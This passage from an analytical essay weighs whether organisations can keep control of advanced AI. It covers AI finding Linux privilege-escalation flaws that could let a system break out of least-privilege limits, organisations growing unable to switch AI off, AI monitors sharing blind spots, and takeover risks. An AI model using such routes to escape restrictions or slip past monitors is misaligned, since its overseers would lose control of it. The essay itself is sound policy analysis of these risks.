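- monitoring and auditing, which let people check what a system is doing and what it has done
- formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program behaves as its specification requires

The charge of incoherence is too strong. Size also has several dimensions, such as height and weight, yet a whale is clearly bigger than a mouse. A machine far better than people at every cognitive task would be superintelligent in a clear enough sense. But the distinction between ability and power, which resembles the one between intelligence and techne, is useful because people can restrict a system's power even if they can't make it less intelligent.

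The distinction weakens when ability helps a system gain power. Genewein and colleagues report that AI found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. These flaws let a user or program already on a computer gain more access than its administrator granted. A system that can find such flaws could break out of the restrictions that least privilege relies on. The same AI work produced draft fixes, so it could make computers more secure if their owners install them before anyone exploits the flaws.

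AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to listing what AI can't do. The organisation, which forecasts AI development, expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, to begin within two to ten years. It thinks the resulting models will be capable enough to make such limits irrelevant. This objection would be serious if the forecast came true, because safeguards that work against today's systems might fail against much more capable ones. But the forecast is about ability, so the objection also needs an explanation of how those models would get the factories, money or legal authority they lacked, or why they wouldn't need them.

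*AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this does not show that AI resembles past technologies. It also disputes that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. The same objection applies to Jebari and Lundborg. If machines slowly overtake the least capable people, organisations gain experience with weak systems, but that experience may not help them much in controlling stronger ones.

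### Organisations that depend on AI

The comparison between organisations and machines assumes that they are separate, which becomes less true as AI does more of an organisation's work. Suppose the engineer's firm, which could finish 19 of its town's 20 jobs, gives planning, ordering and the control of its machines to an AI system and can then finish all 20. If the system fails in the first year, the staff can still finish 19. If it fails ten years later, after the firm has stopped training planners and machinists, the staff can finish only 6.

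The firm has more techne than ever, but much less of an advantage over its own AI system. It could still switch the system off, but would lose 14 jobs by doing so. Although imagining an added input was more useful for forecasting growth, imagining its removal is more useful for assessing control, because an organisation will struggle to restrict a system it can't do without.

A slow transition could make this problem worse. It gives people more time to test safeguards and write laws, as Jebari and Lundborg would expect, but also more time to lose skills and retire old equipment. Organisations could watch for this by switching off AI in one department for a week and recording what its staff can still do. Some hospitals already run similar exercises in which staff work without their computers.

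Organisations could also use some AI systems to monitor others. This would let them oversee more work than people could check, but copies of the same model may miss the same problems. Monitors from a different developer would be more independent, though developers often train their models on similar data with similar methods.

Control also requires time to make decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines history running ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which lasted 13 days, would have been over in 31 hours. AI advisers might help leaders decide faster, but human thought and institutional schedules would still limit the pace. A board that meets every three months would have about 40 meetings during a ten-year transition and three during a ten-month one. Whether machines with a given level of techne can be controlled could therefore depend on how quickly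 they reach it.

Competition adds to the pressure to remove human approval. If one firm has people approve every order its AI system places and a competitor does not, the competitor may be faster and cheaper. Each firm might prefer that both keep people in charge, but neither may want to do so alone. States face the same problem with weapons. A law covering every firm in a market would remove some of the pressure, but it would not bind firms or governments abroad.

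Finally, an organisation could keep control of its AI and still be dangerous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns of a human takeover by whoever controls superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that would limit advanced AI to a few organisations, partly because they also worry about concentrated power. Jebari and Lundborg recommend working on strategies to control AI instead of assuming that control is impossible. Such strategies also need to settle who controls the organisations.
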